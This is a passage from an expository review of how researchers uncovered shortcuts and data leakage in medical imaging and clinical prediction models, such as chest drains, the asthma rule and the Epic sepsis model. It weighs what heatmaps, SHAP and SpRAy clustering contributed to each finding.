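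Winkler and colleagues also made gradient heatmaps, which linked the blue markings to the false alarms. The heatmaps agreed with the experiment, but the researchers had designed the study around ink, so the heatmaps confirmed a known signal. The researchers suggested that the fault arose because melanomas in the training data had ink more often, but this remains a hypothesis.

Heatmaps were a larger part of the evidence in a study of a different skin artifact. The public ISIC collection of skin images has coloured patches, apparently adhesive dressings, in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a network on this collection, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the patches. They then trained another network with a penalty for giving the patches any importance, and its maps highlighted them less.

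The effect on accuracy was small. On pictures without patches, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.87, the network with the penalty 0.89, and a third network, trained without any of the patch pictures, 0.88. On the full test set, which includes patches, the ordinary network and the third one both scored 0.93. Since the third network had never seen a patch in training, the ordinary network's high score on the full set is not evidence of a shortcut. The pictures with patches may be easy to classify for other reasons.

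More worryingly, the network might call a melanoma benign if there is a dressing next to it. The collection has no pictures of this kind, so scores on this test set can't measure the risk. Pasting dressings onto pictures of melanomas would have tested it, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a car. Without that test, the heatmaps are the main evidence that the network relied on the dressings, and they don't show how often it would mistake a melanoma for a benign lesion.

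### Hip fractures and scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, exposed a shortcut by changing the test set. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, along with data about the patients (such as age and a recent fall) and the hospital's handling of them (such as the scanner and the urgency of the order). Their models could predict all 19 variables from the images alone better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model but only 0.78 for fractures. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

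To test whether the fracture detector was using these variables, the researchers paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from as similar a patient as possible. If the detector recognised broken bones, it should still have been able to tell which X-ray in each pair showed the fracture.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC of the fracture detector |
|---|---|
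| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the detector performed close to chance. A careful check can miss this fault, since matching on age and sex alone, as in the third row, would have suggested that the detector was sound.

The result is weaker evidence about medical networks in general than it seems. To save time, Badgeley and colleagues used an existing network trained on everyday photographs to reduce each image to ten numbers, then fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fracture detector with so little other information was likely to depend on the scanner. When the researchers ran the same test on another team's detector, which first zoomed in on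 the hip joint and kept much more detail, the AUROC was 0.99 with or without matching. They had fewer variables to match on in that test, but they found no sign of the same fault.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In 2018, Zech and colleagues warned that a network might learn to detect the drain instead of the air, and then miss pneumothorax in emergency patients not yet treated.

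*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax.

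These labels take a radiologist's time, and someone must first suspect a problem, so the researchers also tried an automatic method. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. Someone would still have had to inspect the groups to recognise this difference. The same method failed to separate the relevant subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

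A difference in accuracy between subgroups does not prove that the network uses the drain, since patients with drains may differ in other visible ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides some further evidence. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women, and the share of patients with drains also differs by sex. When the researchers balanced the test and training data by drains, the difference in performance between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of that difference.

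Drains remain a concern in newer models, though the latest evidence is less clear. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a medical model trained on images and text. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of its image network and trained each to recognise pneumothorax. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a difference much smaller than the 2019 gap.

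The two gaps may not measure the same thing. If each subgroup's score compares patients with and without pneumothorax who all have drains, the drain cannot help the model tell them apart, so even a model that relies heavily on drains might show no gap. Pedersen and colleagues also used automatic drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when they looked at five standout images, three had drains that the labels had missed.

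Their other evidence was that the probes' confidence rose sharply in the later layers, where earlier experiments had found that planted, localised shortcuts emerge. But it rose for pneumothorax cases both with and without drains, as it might if the network were recognising the disease. The study gives reason to suspect that the network relies on the drains, and editing them out of the images would help to settle whether it does.

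### When heatmaps look reassuring

In all of these cases the researchers were looking for flaws, but developers more often publish heatmaps as evidence that a model is sound. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) presents 16 Grad-CAM maps, for the eight cancers with the highest predicted probability and the eight normal scans with the lowest. In the cancer cases, the highlighting fell mainly on the central prostate and pelvis. The paper cites this as support for its model having learned relevant features rather than artifacts.

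This is weak support because the images are all ones the model classified correctly and with the most confidence, while shortcuts often show up in errors. Eight cancer scans are also too few to reveal an uncommon artifact reliably. Location is only a rough guide, because a scanner's signature can be present inside the prostate as well as outside it.

A COVID-19 study shows that attribution maps can look plausible even when the data is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that LRP maps for their classifier highlighted areas of the lungs that radiologists consider important, yet their experiments pointed to a bias in the database. Their system also outlined the lungs, which may have made highlighting there more likely regardless of what the classifier had learned.

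### What exposed each artifact

| Case | Artifact | What first raised suspicion | What confirmed it | What heatmaps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Hospital of origin | External test | Varying the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals | Showed how a separate network recognised the hospital |
| COVID-19 | Markers, shoulder position | Knowledge of how the data were pooled, then an external test | Swapping markers, moving shoulders | Suggested which cues to edit |
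| Melanoma | Surgical ink | Suspected before the study began | Photographing the same moles with and without ink | Agreed with the experiment |
| Skin cancer | Coloured patches | Patches visible in the benign pictures | No edit test | Main evidence that the network used them |
| Hip fracture | Scanner and other hospital variables | Earlier pneumonia study | Matched test sets | Not used |
| Pneumothorax, 2019 | Chest drain | Manual review of errors | Drain labels, without an edit test | Not used |
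| Pneumothorax, 2026 | Chest drain | Earlier drain studies | Not settled | Not used |

In all seven cases, something other than a heatmap raised the first suspicion. Heatmaps helped most in the COVID-19 study, where the team had a general worry about the data and used the maps to identify specific cues it could edit. This was useful because an external test can show that something is wrong without showing what to fix, but it is a much smaller contribution than discovering an unknown shortcut in a trusted model.

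The table doesn't show that heatmaps would have failed in the other cases. Nobody reported trying them on the drains and missing the problem, and a drain is a distinct object that a heatmap might well highlight. Like the horse tag case, these published cases don't provide a detection rate.

The alternatives also have gaps. Comparing subgroups works only for recorded features, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that hospital records don't mention. Manual review depends on what people can see, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images although human experts could see no sign of it. External validation needs another hospital's data,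 and it would probably miss a model's reliance on chest drains, since hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with the same kind of tube.

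## Case reports: leakage and wrong rules in tabular prediction models

Many hospital prediction models use tables, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. Attributions are easier to interpret in a table than in an image, because a column already has a name, such as "antibiotic order", while someone has to work out what a bright patch on an X-ray means. But developers can read the column names without computing attributions, so an attribution method only helps if it draws attention to a fault they would otherwise have missed.

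### A model that people can read

In a glass-box model, a person can inspect the whole calculation. One example is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

If y is death, E[y] is the probability p of dying, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, and the curve fⱼ shows how much feature j adds or subtracts at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

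In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used an extended version that adds terms for selected pairs of features, which people can view as coloured grids. They trained it to predict death among 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843), so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this task.

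To explain a prediction, a reader looks up the height of each curve at the patient's values and adds the heights. A baseline risk of 10% is a log odds of about −2.2. Being under 50 contributes about −0.27 and being 86 contributes about +0.35, so if the other terms sum to zero, the predicted risks are 8% and 14%. In a GAM without pairwise terms, these heights are also the SHAP values if SHAP treats the features as independent. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete or redraw one without changing the rest of the model.

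### Asthma and pneumonia

One of the terms lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Researchers had first noticed this pattern in the mid-1990s, in a project to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. One of the project's methods learned readable if–then rules, including one that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. As Caruana and colleagues explain, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors used a model with this pattern to decide who could go home, patients with asthma might not get the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

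The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers reasoned, without looking inside the networks, that these must have learned the asthma rule from the same data. They could have repaired that fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but an expert could correct that by changing the weight.

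In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a glass-box model to confirm a known signal, and the model also led them to new suspicions. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. They said that this needed further investigation. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led them to a fault they could confirm in the data. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a value of zero, apparently because the records used zero for both "normal" and "not measured". A simple chart of the heart-rate values would have revealed the same problem.

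Reading every curve is practical with 56 terms, but much harder with thousands. The same researchers built a second model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For this model they showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Such a review could easily miss a curve like the one for asthma, particularly because that curve lowers the predicted risk.

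*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk abstract, calls the asthma rule "a true pattern in the data". In this respect the rule differs from a copyright tag on a horse photograph. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. Hospital records show only the 5% rate. A model that predicts 5% is accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and an attribution showing that asthma lowers the prediction correctly describes the model. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the 20% risk.

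The usual checks don't expose this mistake. An edit test would show that the model uses asthma, but not that the rule is dangerous. The rule would also hold for held-out patients from the same hospitals, and for patients from any other hospital that treats asthma the same way. To find the mistake, someone has to know how doctors treated the patients. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally. Practitioners also make this mistake with SHAP plots.

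### How a SHAP plot can expose target leakage

The asthma rule isn't target leakage, because doctors can know about a patient's asthma when they need the prediction. Leakage would occur if, for example, a model predicted a disease from a prescription that doctors write only after diagnosing it.

A SHAP summary plot can make such a column conspicuous. It has a row for each feature and, within each row, a dot for each patient. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that patient, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. The software usually sorts the rows by mean absolute SHAP value:

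Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for patient i, and n is the number of patients. If many patients take the drug, its row will probably be at the top, with their dots far to the right of everyone else's. But a legitimate, very strong predictor produces the same picture, so to recognize the leak, the reader has to know that the drug is prescribed after the diagnosis.

A wrong rule about a less common feature is easier to miss. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature with weight w that applies to a fraction q of patients has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2q(1 − q)|w|. With a weight of −0.3, that is 0.15 if half the patients have the feature, but only 0.054 if one in ten does. A rule like the one for asthma could therefore appear far down the plot, and the reader would have to notice that its dots were on the wrong side.

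### Blood pressure drugs and hypertension

In a well-documented case of leakage, a model predicted who would develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within a year, with an AUROC of 0.870 on data from the following year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed out in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that five of the model's six most important features were common hypertension drugs, including lisinopril and amlodipine. The model may have been identifying people who already had hypertension but whose records didn't yet include the diagnosis.

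They found the drugs in a feature importance ranking in the original paper's appendix. The ranking was not a SHAP plot, but one might well have shown the same drugs. The ranking did not lead the model's developers to remove the drugs. Their 2018 article discussed demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors, although these were not near the top of the ranking. A doctor could also have spotted the drugs in a plain list of the model's inputs.

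The critics, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues, had no corrected score for this model and asked its developers to provide one. To show how much leakage can inflate a score, they ran their own test on data about COVID-19 patients. They predicted admission to intensive care with and without a column for mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after admission. Removing the column lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the share of predicted admissions that were correct from 49% to 17%. The comparison isolates the column's effect, but they chose that column because they already knew it was a leak, so the test does not show how to find one.

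### Antibiotics and sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic sepsis model, from the hospital software company Epic Systems, calculates a patient's risk every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took the highest score from each stay, first using all the scores and then only those from before certain events, including signs of treatment (orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

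| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had started to act, the Epic model did no better than guessing. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers moved the cut-off time earlier. They didn't change the inputs, so this doesn't show how much the AUROC would fall if antibiotics were removed from the model. An earlier cut-off also leaves less information of every other kind. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15, so much of the Epic model's drop probably reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier.

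Attribution did not find this fault. Kamran and colleagues compared the times of the model's scores with the times of orders, and cite a 2021 news article that had already suggested that the model's variables were one reason it performed poorly. The Epic model is a form of logistic regression, so anyone with access to its weights could have read them directly, but the model is proprietary.

Deleting the antibiotic column might not have solved the problem. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers used only scores from before a blood culture order, which suggests that diagnostic tests also carry information about what doctors suspect. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (University of Michigan, 2024) that some of the model's data probably encodes that suspicion.

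Using only data from before the official onset of sepsis doesn't remove this information either. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. Data cut off when the patient meets that definition can therefore still include hours of treatment.

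These results are for an older version of the model. Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021 and has since released it, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Leaks that SHAP helped to find

SHAP revealed a suspicious column in a study of 1,121 children at an Indian hospital. Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, trained models to distinguish four diagnoses, including wheeze. They had tried to prevent leakage by replacing diagnostic words in the doctors' notes with a neutral marker. A SHAP analysis of the training data still gave unusually high importance to notes from the respiratory examination. When the researchers read these notes, they found phrases such as "wheeze present" and removed the column. Their best model was then 85.8%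 accurate on the test set.

SHAP helped the researchers find which notes to read after their first precaution had failed. It is less clear that the whole column was a leak. A doctor listens to a child's chest before making a diagnosis, so a tool that doctors use after the examination could legitimately include what they heard. SHAP cannot distinguish the phrase "wheeze present", which comes close to stating one of the diagnoses, from a crackling sound, which is ordinary evidence of pneumonia.

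In another case, the researchers could have found the leak without SHAP. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026) used data from a large American screening trial. Feature selection and explainability analysis flagged variables that seemed too predictive, and these turned out to describe events after diagnosis, including death. After the researchers removed eight such variables, the AUROC was 0.840. But they had picked candidate variables from several sections of the trial's data dictionary, including one called "Cancer Diagnosis", and a careful look at that heading would have raised the same concern.

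A suspiciously high score can reveal leakage. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* (2026), four of five models predicted ovarian cancer with an AUROC of at least 0.9999 when they used every numeric column. The researchers considered this implausible for such data and audited the columns. With a restricted panel of biomarkers, the AUROC was about 0.70. Part of that drop may come from removing legitimate columns as well as leaked ones.

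A high rank can also leave it unclear whether a feature is a fair predictor or a leak. In *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026), respiratory support dominated the SHAP ranking for a model that predicted death in intensive care. The researchers considered it clinically coherent that more support meant a higher predicted risk. Respiratory support could be a fair predictor if it had started before the moment of prediction, or a leak if it had started later, but the SHAP plot would look the same in both cases.

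The same study tested for leakage by shuffling the outcomes among patients and repeating the evaluation. The AUROC for one of the models fell to 0.548, close to chance, which the researchers took as evidence against systematic leakage. But shuffling also breaks the link between a leaked column and the outcome, so even a model given an exact copy of the original outcomes would do no better than chance after the shuffle. The test can catch some faults in the evaluation procedure, but it can't show whether a column leaks the outcome.

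### Leaks that no single column reveals

A summary plot reveals leakage best when one column carries most of the leaked information. Suppose the leak adds 3 to the log odds of patients who have the disease. A single column that adds all 3 will stand out, but if 30 columns recording aspects of the same treatment contribute equally, each adds only 0.1 and ranks below a legitimate feature that adds 0.2. Some fitting methods can spread a leak this way; ridge regression, for instance, gives identical columns equal weights.

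SHAP values are additive, so a developer can total them over a group of related columns, but someone has to know which columns belong together. Removing one suspicious column and retraining may not help, because the model can recover the same information from the others. In the pneumonia data, a model retrained without the asthma column could still use the columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease. Editing a glass-box model directly has an advantage here, because deleting a curve without retraining leaves the other curves unchanged.

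Other leaks come from how the data is split rather than from a column. If a patient has two hospital stays, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model may then do well partly because it has memorised that patient's combination of age, weight and blood results. A SHAP plot would correctly show that the model used these features, which would look sensible. A developer can find the leak by checking whether any patient appears in both sets.

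Resampling can cause a similar problem. When a disease is rare, developers often duplicate the records of sick patients or create artificial patients by blending similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, near-copies of the same person can appear in both the training and test data. Shetty and colleagues avoided this by creating artificial patients only within the training part of each split.

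Their paper also contains a possible leak that a SHAP audit would be unlikely to catch. It describes filling in missing values with averages, but the printed formula averages over patients with the same diagnosis. If the software did this, each filled-in value would carry information about the diagnosis the model was meant to predict. A summary plot would attribute the effect to the oxygen level or blood test whose gaps had been filled, so nothing would look wrong. The formula may be a misprint, and reading the code would settle this.

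### How researchers found most of the known leaks

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) provide the broadest evidence in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They collected 22 papers that had reported errors in machine learning research across 17 fields. All 22 described leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers reporting errors across 30 fields, with 648 papers affected.

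Their definition of "leakage" includes both target leakage and faults in how researchers split, process or sample their data. Of the 41 papers on the updated list, only seven mention illegitimate features, the type of leakage a SHAP plot is best suited to expose. The other 34 list only problems such as having no separate test set, using test data to choose features, or putting related samples in both the training and test sets.

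These counts don't measure how common each type is. Most of the reviews covered only published papers, not code or data, so they were more likely to find errors visible in the text, such as a missing test set. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore describe their total as a lower bound.

They also did their own investigation of civil war prediction models. Out of 124 papers, 12 met their criteria, which included sharing complete code and data. When they reviewed the text and code, they found leakage in four papers, the same four that had reported complex models beating logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three cases and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth. One of the four had used proxies for the outcome as features, which an attribution method might have flagged. The errors in the other three involved missing values, which were filled in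 either by processing the training and test data together or by wrongly reusing a dataset with the gaps already filled. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of the four errors just by reading the papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose 21 questions that researchers should answer about their data, features and test set. One of the main requirements is an argument for why every feature is legitimate, which they say takes knowledge of the subject. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues go further and say that no statistical method can identify leakage. That is too strong if it means that statistics can't help, since a SHAP ranking led Shetty and colleagues to the column of notes that contained the leak, though they had to read the notes to find it.

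The same kinds of leakage still occur. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review, considered four recurring mechanisms: columns that encode the disease, columns that contain later information, processing the data before splitting it, and having the same person in both the training and test sets. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2026) acknowledges that blood pressure was both a predictor and part of the definition of the outcome. Anyone who compared that definition with the list of inputs could have seen the problem before training a model.

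## Dataset surveys: clustering thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues missed a shortcut in their own network even though they had looked through heatmaps for every class. Such misses can happen by chance alone. If a fraction q of the images carry an artifact, a random sample of n heatmaps includes none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The copyright tag is on a fifth of the horse pictures, so a sample of ten would include no tagged picture with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If an artifact is on only 1% of the images, a reviewer needs 299 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way would take about 300,000 heatmaps.

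### How spectral relevance analysis works

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from the same 2019 paper, sorts the heatmaps by computer so that a person only has to look at a few groups of them. It has five steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and cluster the resulting network.
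4. Use the gaps between the network's eigenvalues to decide how many distinct clusters there are.
5. Have a person inspect the clusters and judge whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

The third and fourth steps use a technique called spectral clustering. A common measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity score equals 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. The software stores these scores as link strengths in a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group that has no links to the rest. Suppose three heatmaps highlight a tag and three highlight a horse, with links of strength 1 within each group and none between them. If we ignore each heatmap's link to itself, the eigenvalues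 are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The jump after the second eigenvalue shows two groups. Real groups usually have weak links between them, so some of the zeros become small positive values, but a large jump still suggests distinct clusters.

The method clusters heatmaps because clustering the photographs themselves would also group them by things the model ignores.

### Horses and aeroplanes

For the older Fisher vector model, SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four clusters. The heatmaps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The heatmaps in the other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. The tag clusters confirmed a signal the researchers already knew about.

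The survey led to the discovery that the neural network was using padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. The eigenvalues for this class had unusually large gaps, and one of the clusters contained heatmaps that highlighted the padding. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

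This is the best evidence that clustering can find shortcuts that people miss, but it is only one case. The researchers had no list of the network's other shortcuts, so they could not measure how many SpRAy had missed.

### Why a cue has to recur in a similar place and shape

Clustering pixel maps works only if the cue looks much the same from one heatmap to the next. Suppose each heatmap is a grid of zeros with a single bright cell of value 1. Two heatmaps with the tag in the same cell have a distance of zero. If the tag is at the bottom left in one and the top right in the other, they differ by 1 in two cells, so their squared distance is 2. A heatmap with its bright cell on the horse's head is also at a squared distance of 2 from each, so by this measure the two tag heatmaps are no more similar to each other than to the horse heatmap.

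This probably explains why the copyright tag produced two clusters, since resizing a tall picture and a wide one to the same shape changes the tag's position and proportions. Shrinking the heatmaps helps a little, because nearby positions merge into one cell.

The cue also has to set some pictures apart from others. If every horse picture had the same tag, the heatmaps might form a single cluster with no gap, but a reviewer would then have a good chance of spotting the tag in the first heatmap.

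### Scaling up to ImageNet

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied SpRAy to ImageNet and the image network VGG-16. Comparing the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by eye was impractical, so they ranked the classes with a separability score, which is high when a class's clusters are far apart compared with the spread within each cluster.

The search found various suspicious clusters. Some pictures of cardboard boxes had a watermark in Chinese characters, some pictures of mountain bikes had a grey border, and some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) showed mannequins whose heads the heatmaps highlighted. The "laptop" class scored highest because many of its pictures were near-copies of one computer-generated image of a laptop lid.

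To check the ranking, the team manually reviewed the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. A high score was a strong sign of a suspicious cluster, but a low score did not rule one out. The check relied on the researchers' own judgement, so it could not count artifacts that they failed to recognise.

Distinct clusters can also be harmless. When the team divided the "swimming trunks" pictures into 32 clusters, the two most distinct contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third most distinct contained men's upper bodies, which the team considered a shortcut. These clusters separated best when the team used attributions from an intermediate layer instead of pixel maps. Deeper layers respond to a pattern in a wider range of positions, so they suit cues whose position varies between pictures. Simple cues in a fixed place, such as the grey border, separated best at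 the pixel level.

Anders and colleagues also ran a planted-signal test with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of it, each with 20% of the images of one digit coloured, and trained a network on each version. They then coloured every test image to see how much each network relied on the colour. The separability score was high for six of the ten digits. Five of those six networks relied heavily on the colour, and their accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30%. The colour caused comparatively little confusion in the sixth, for the digit 1. The score was close to zero for the digit 8, even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, so SpRAy missed at least one planted shortcut. It might have missed more if the researchers had added the attributions for red, green and blue together, as people often do when they draw a heatmap.

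Looking for unusual images without attributions can be even less reliable. In another experiment, the team put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a different dataset. An existing method that detects outliers in a network's internal activations identified the patched pictures no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5). The same method worked perfectly on a backdoor, where the team put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled them "airplane". They did not run SpRAy on these pictures, so we don't know whether it would have found the patch.

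### Searching by hiding objects

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) searched a whole dataset with an edit test instead of clustering heatmaps. Their method, SPIRE, tests many pairs of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Software can use these outlines to cover the people in a picture of a tennis racket and check whether the network still detects the racket. Covering the people changed the network's answer 63% of the time.

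In 29 of about 2,700 object pairs tested, hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. A person still has to decide which of these patterns are spurious.

Unedited photographs also supported the racket result, which matters because covering part of a picture might cause errors for unrelated reasons. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without them.

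Some of the patterns would have been hard to guess from the data. Hiding people often changed the prediction for toothbrushes, although people were no more common in toothbrush pictures than in the whole dataset (54% in both). The network had also learned to treat a cat as evidence that there was no tie. Conversely, some strong correlations had little effect. When Plumb and colleagues built training sets with artificially strong links between 13 pairs of objects, the networks barely relied on the link for five of the pairs.

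In one of their examples, a network no longer detected the racket in a tennis picture when the researchers hid the player, but it still reported one when they hid the racket instead. A gradient map of the picture could mislead readers by suggesting that the network was ignoring the player.

SPIRE's main limitation is that it can test only objects that someone has outlined. Nobody outlines copyright tags or padding, so it would have missed both artifacts in the PASCAL VOC pictures. SpRAy doesn't need outlines, but it doesn't measure how much a cue changes the predictions.

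### Repairing the model

Once developers know which images contain an artifact, they can try to make the model ignore it. Anders and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this. The first, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to pictures of every class and continues training, so that it no longer points to one class. The second, P-ClArC, needs no further training and removes the artifact from the network's internal features:

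h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the list of features for a picture, v is a vector of length 1 whose direction separates pictures with the artifact from clean pictures, and z is the average feature list of the clean pictures. The formula moves x along v to the average position of the clean pictures and doesn't change x in directions perpendicular to v. This works well only if v captures the artifact and no useful information.

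To test A-ClArC, the researchers pasted each artifact onto every test picture from 100 ImageNet classes. An ordinary network's accuracy collapsed when the artifact was a jigsaw-puzzle pattern, while the repaired network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The repair also clearly helped with the Chinese watermark. But a watermark from the "garbage truck" class, which formed a well-separated cluster with bright heatmaps, had little effect on either network. The cluster correctly showed that the watermark recurred but was a poor guide to how much it affected the networks.

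They also tested P-ClArC on a skin classifier, targeting the coloured dressings that appear in many benign pictures. When they added the "dressing" direction to every picture's features, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of a benign mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. This suggests that a dressing could make the classifier miss a melanoma, but the direction may have captured more than the dressing. P-ClArC reversed nearly all of the change, but this is weak evidence that it repaired the classifier, because it removed the same direction that the test had added.

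The repair worked less well on a classifier that used shirt collars to recognise men. The team computed the collar direction only from pictures of men, since few women in the dataset wore collars. The repair reduced the influence of collars on predictions for men, but not reliably for women, the group the shortcut was likely to harm. It also treated a pearl necklace as a collar, and the classifier's overall accuracy fell.

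Plumb and colleagues repaired their network by adding edited photographs that weakened the link between objects, then retraining its last layer. Across the patterns they had found in COCO, average precision rose only from 46.2% to 47.3% on a rebalanced test in which the shortcut no longer helped. The method worked much better on a smaller task, where a network used aeroplanes to distinguish runways from streets. Its score on the rebalanced test rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, while its score on the original test fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. A small drop is expected when a model stops using a cue that helps on the original data.

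### An independent test with known groups

Delzer and Bender (2026) ran the most thorough test of SpRAy's clusters in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five image datasets in which they knew the shortcut and could label every picture. Each had two classes and a cue with two values, which made four groups.

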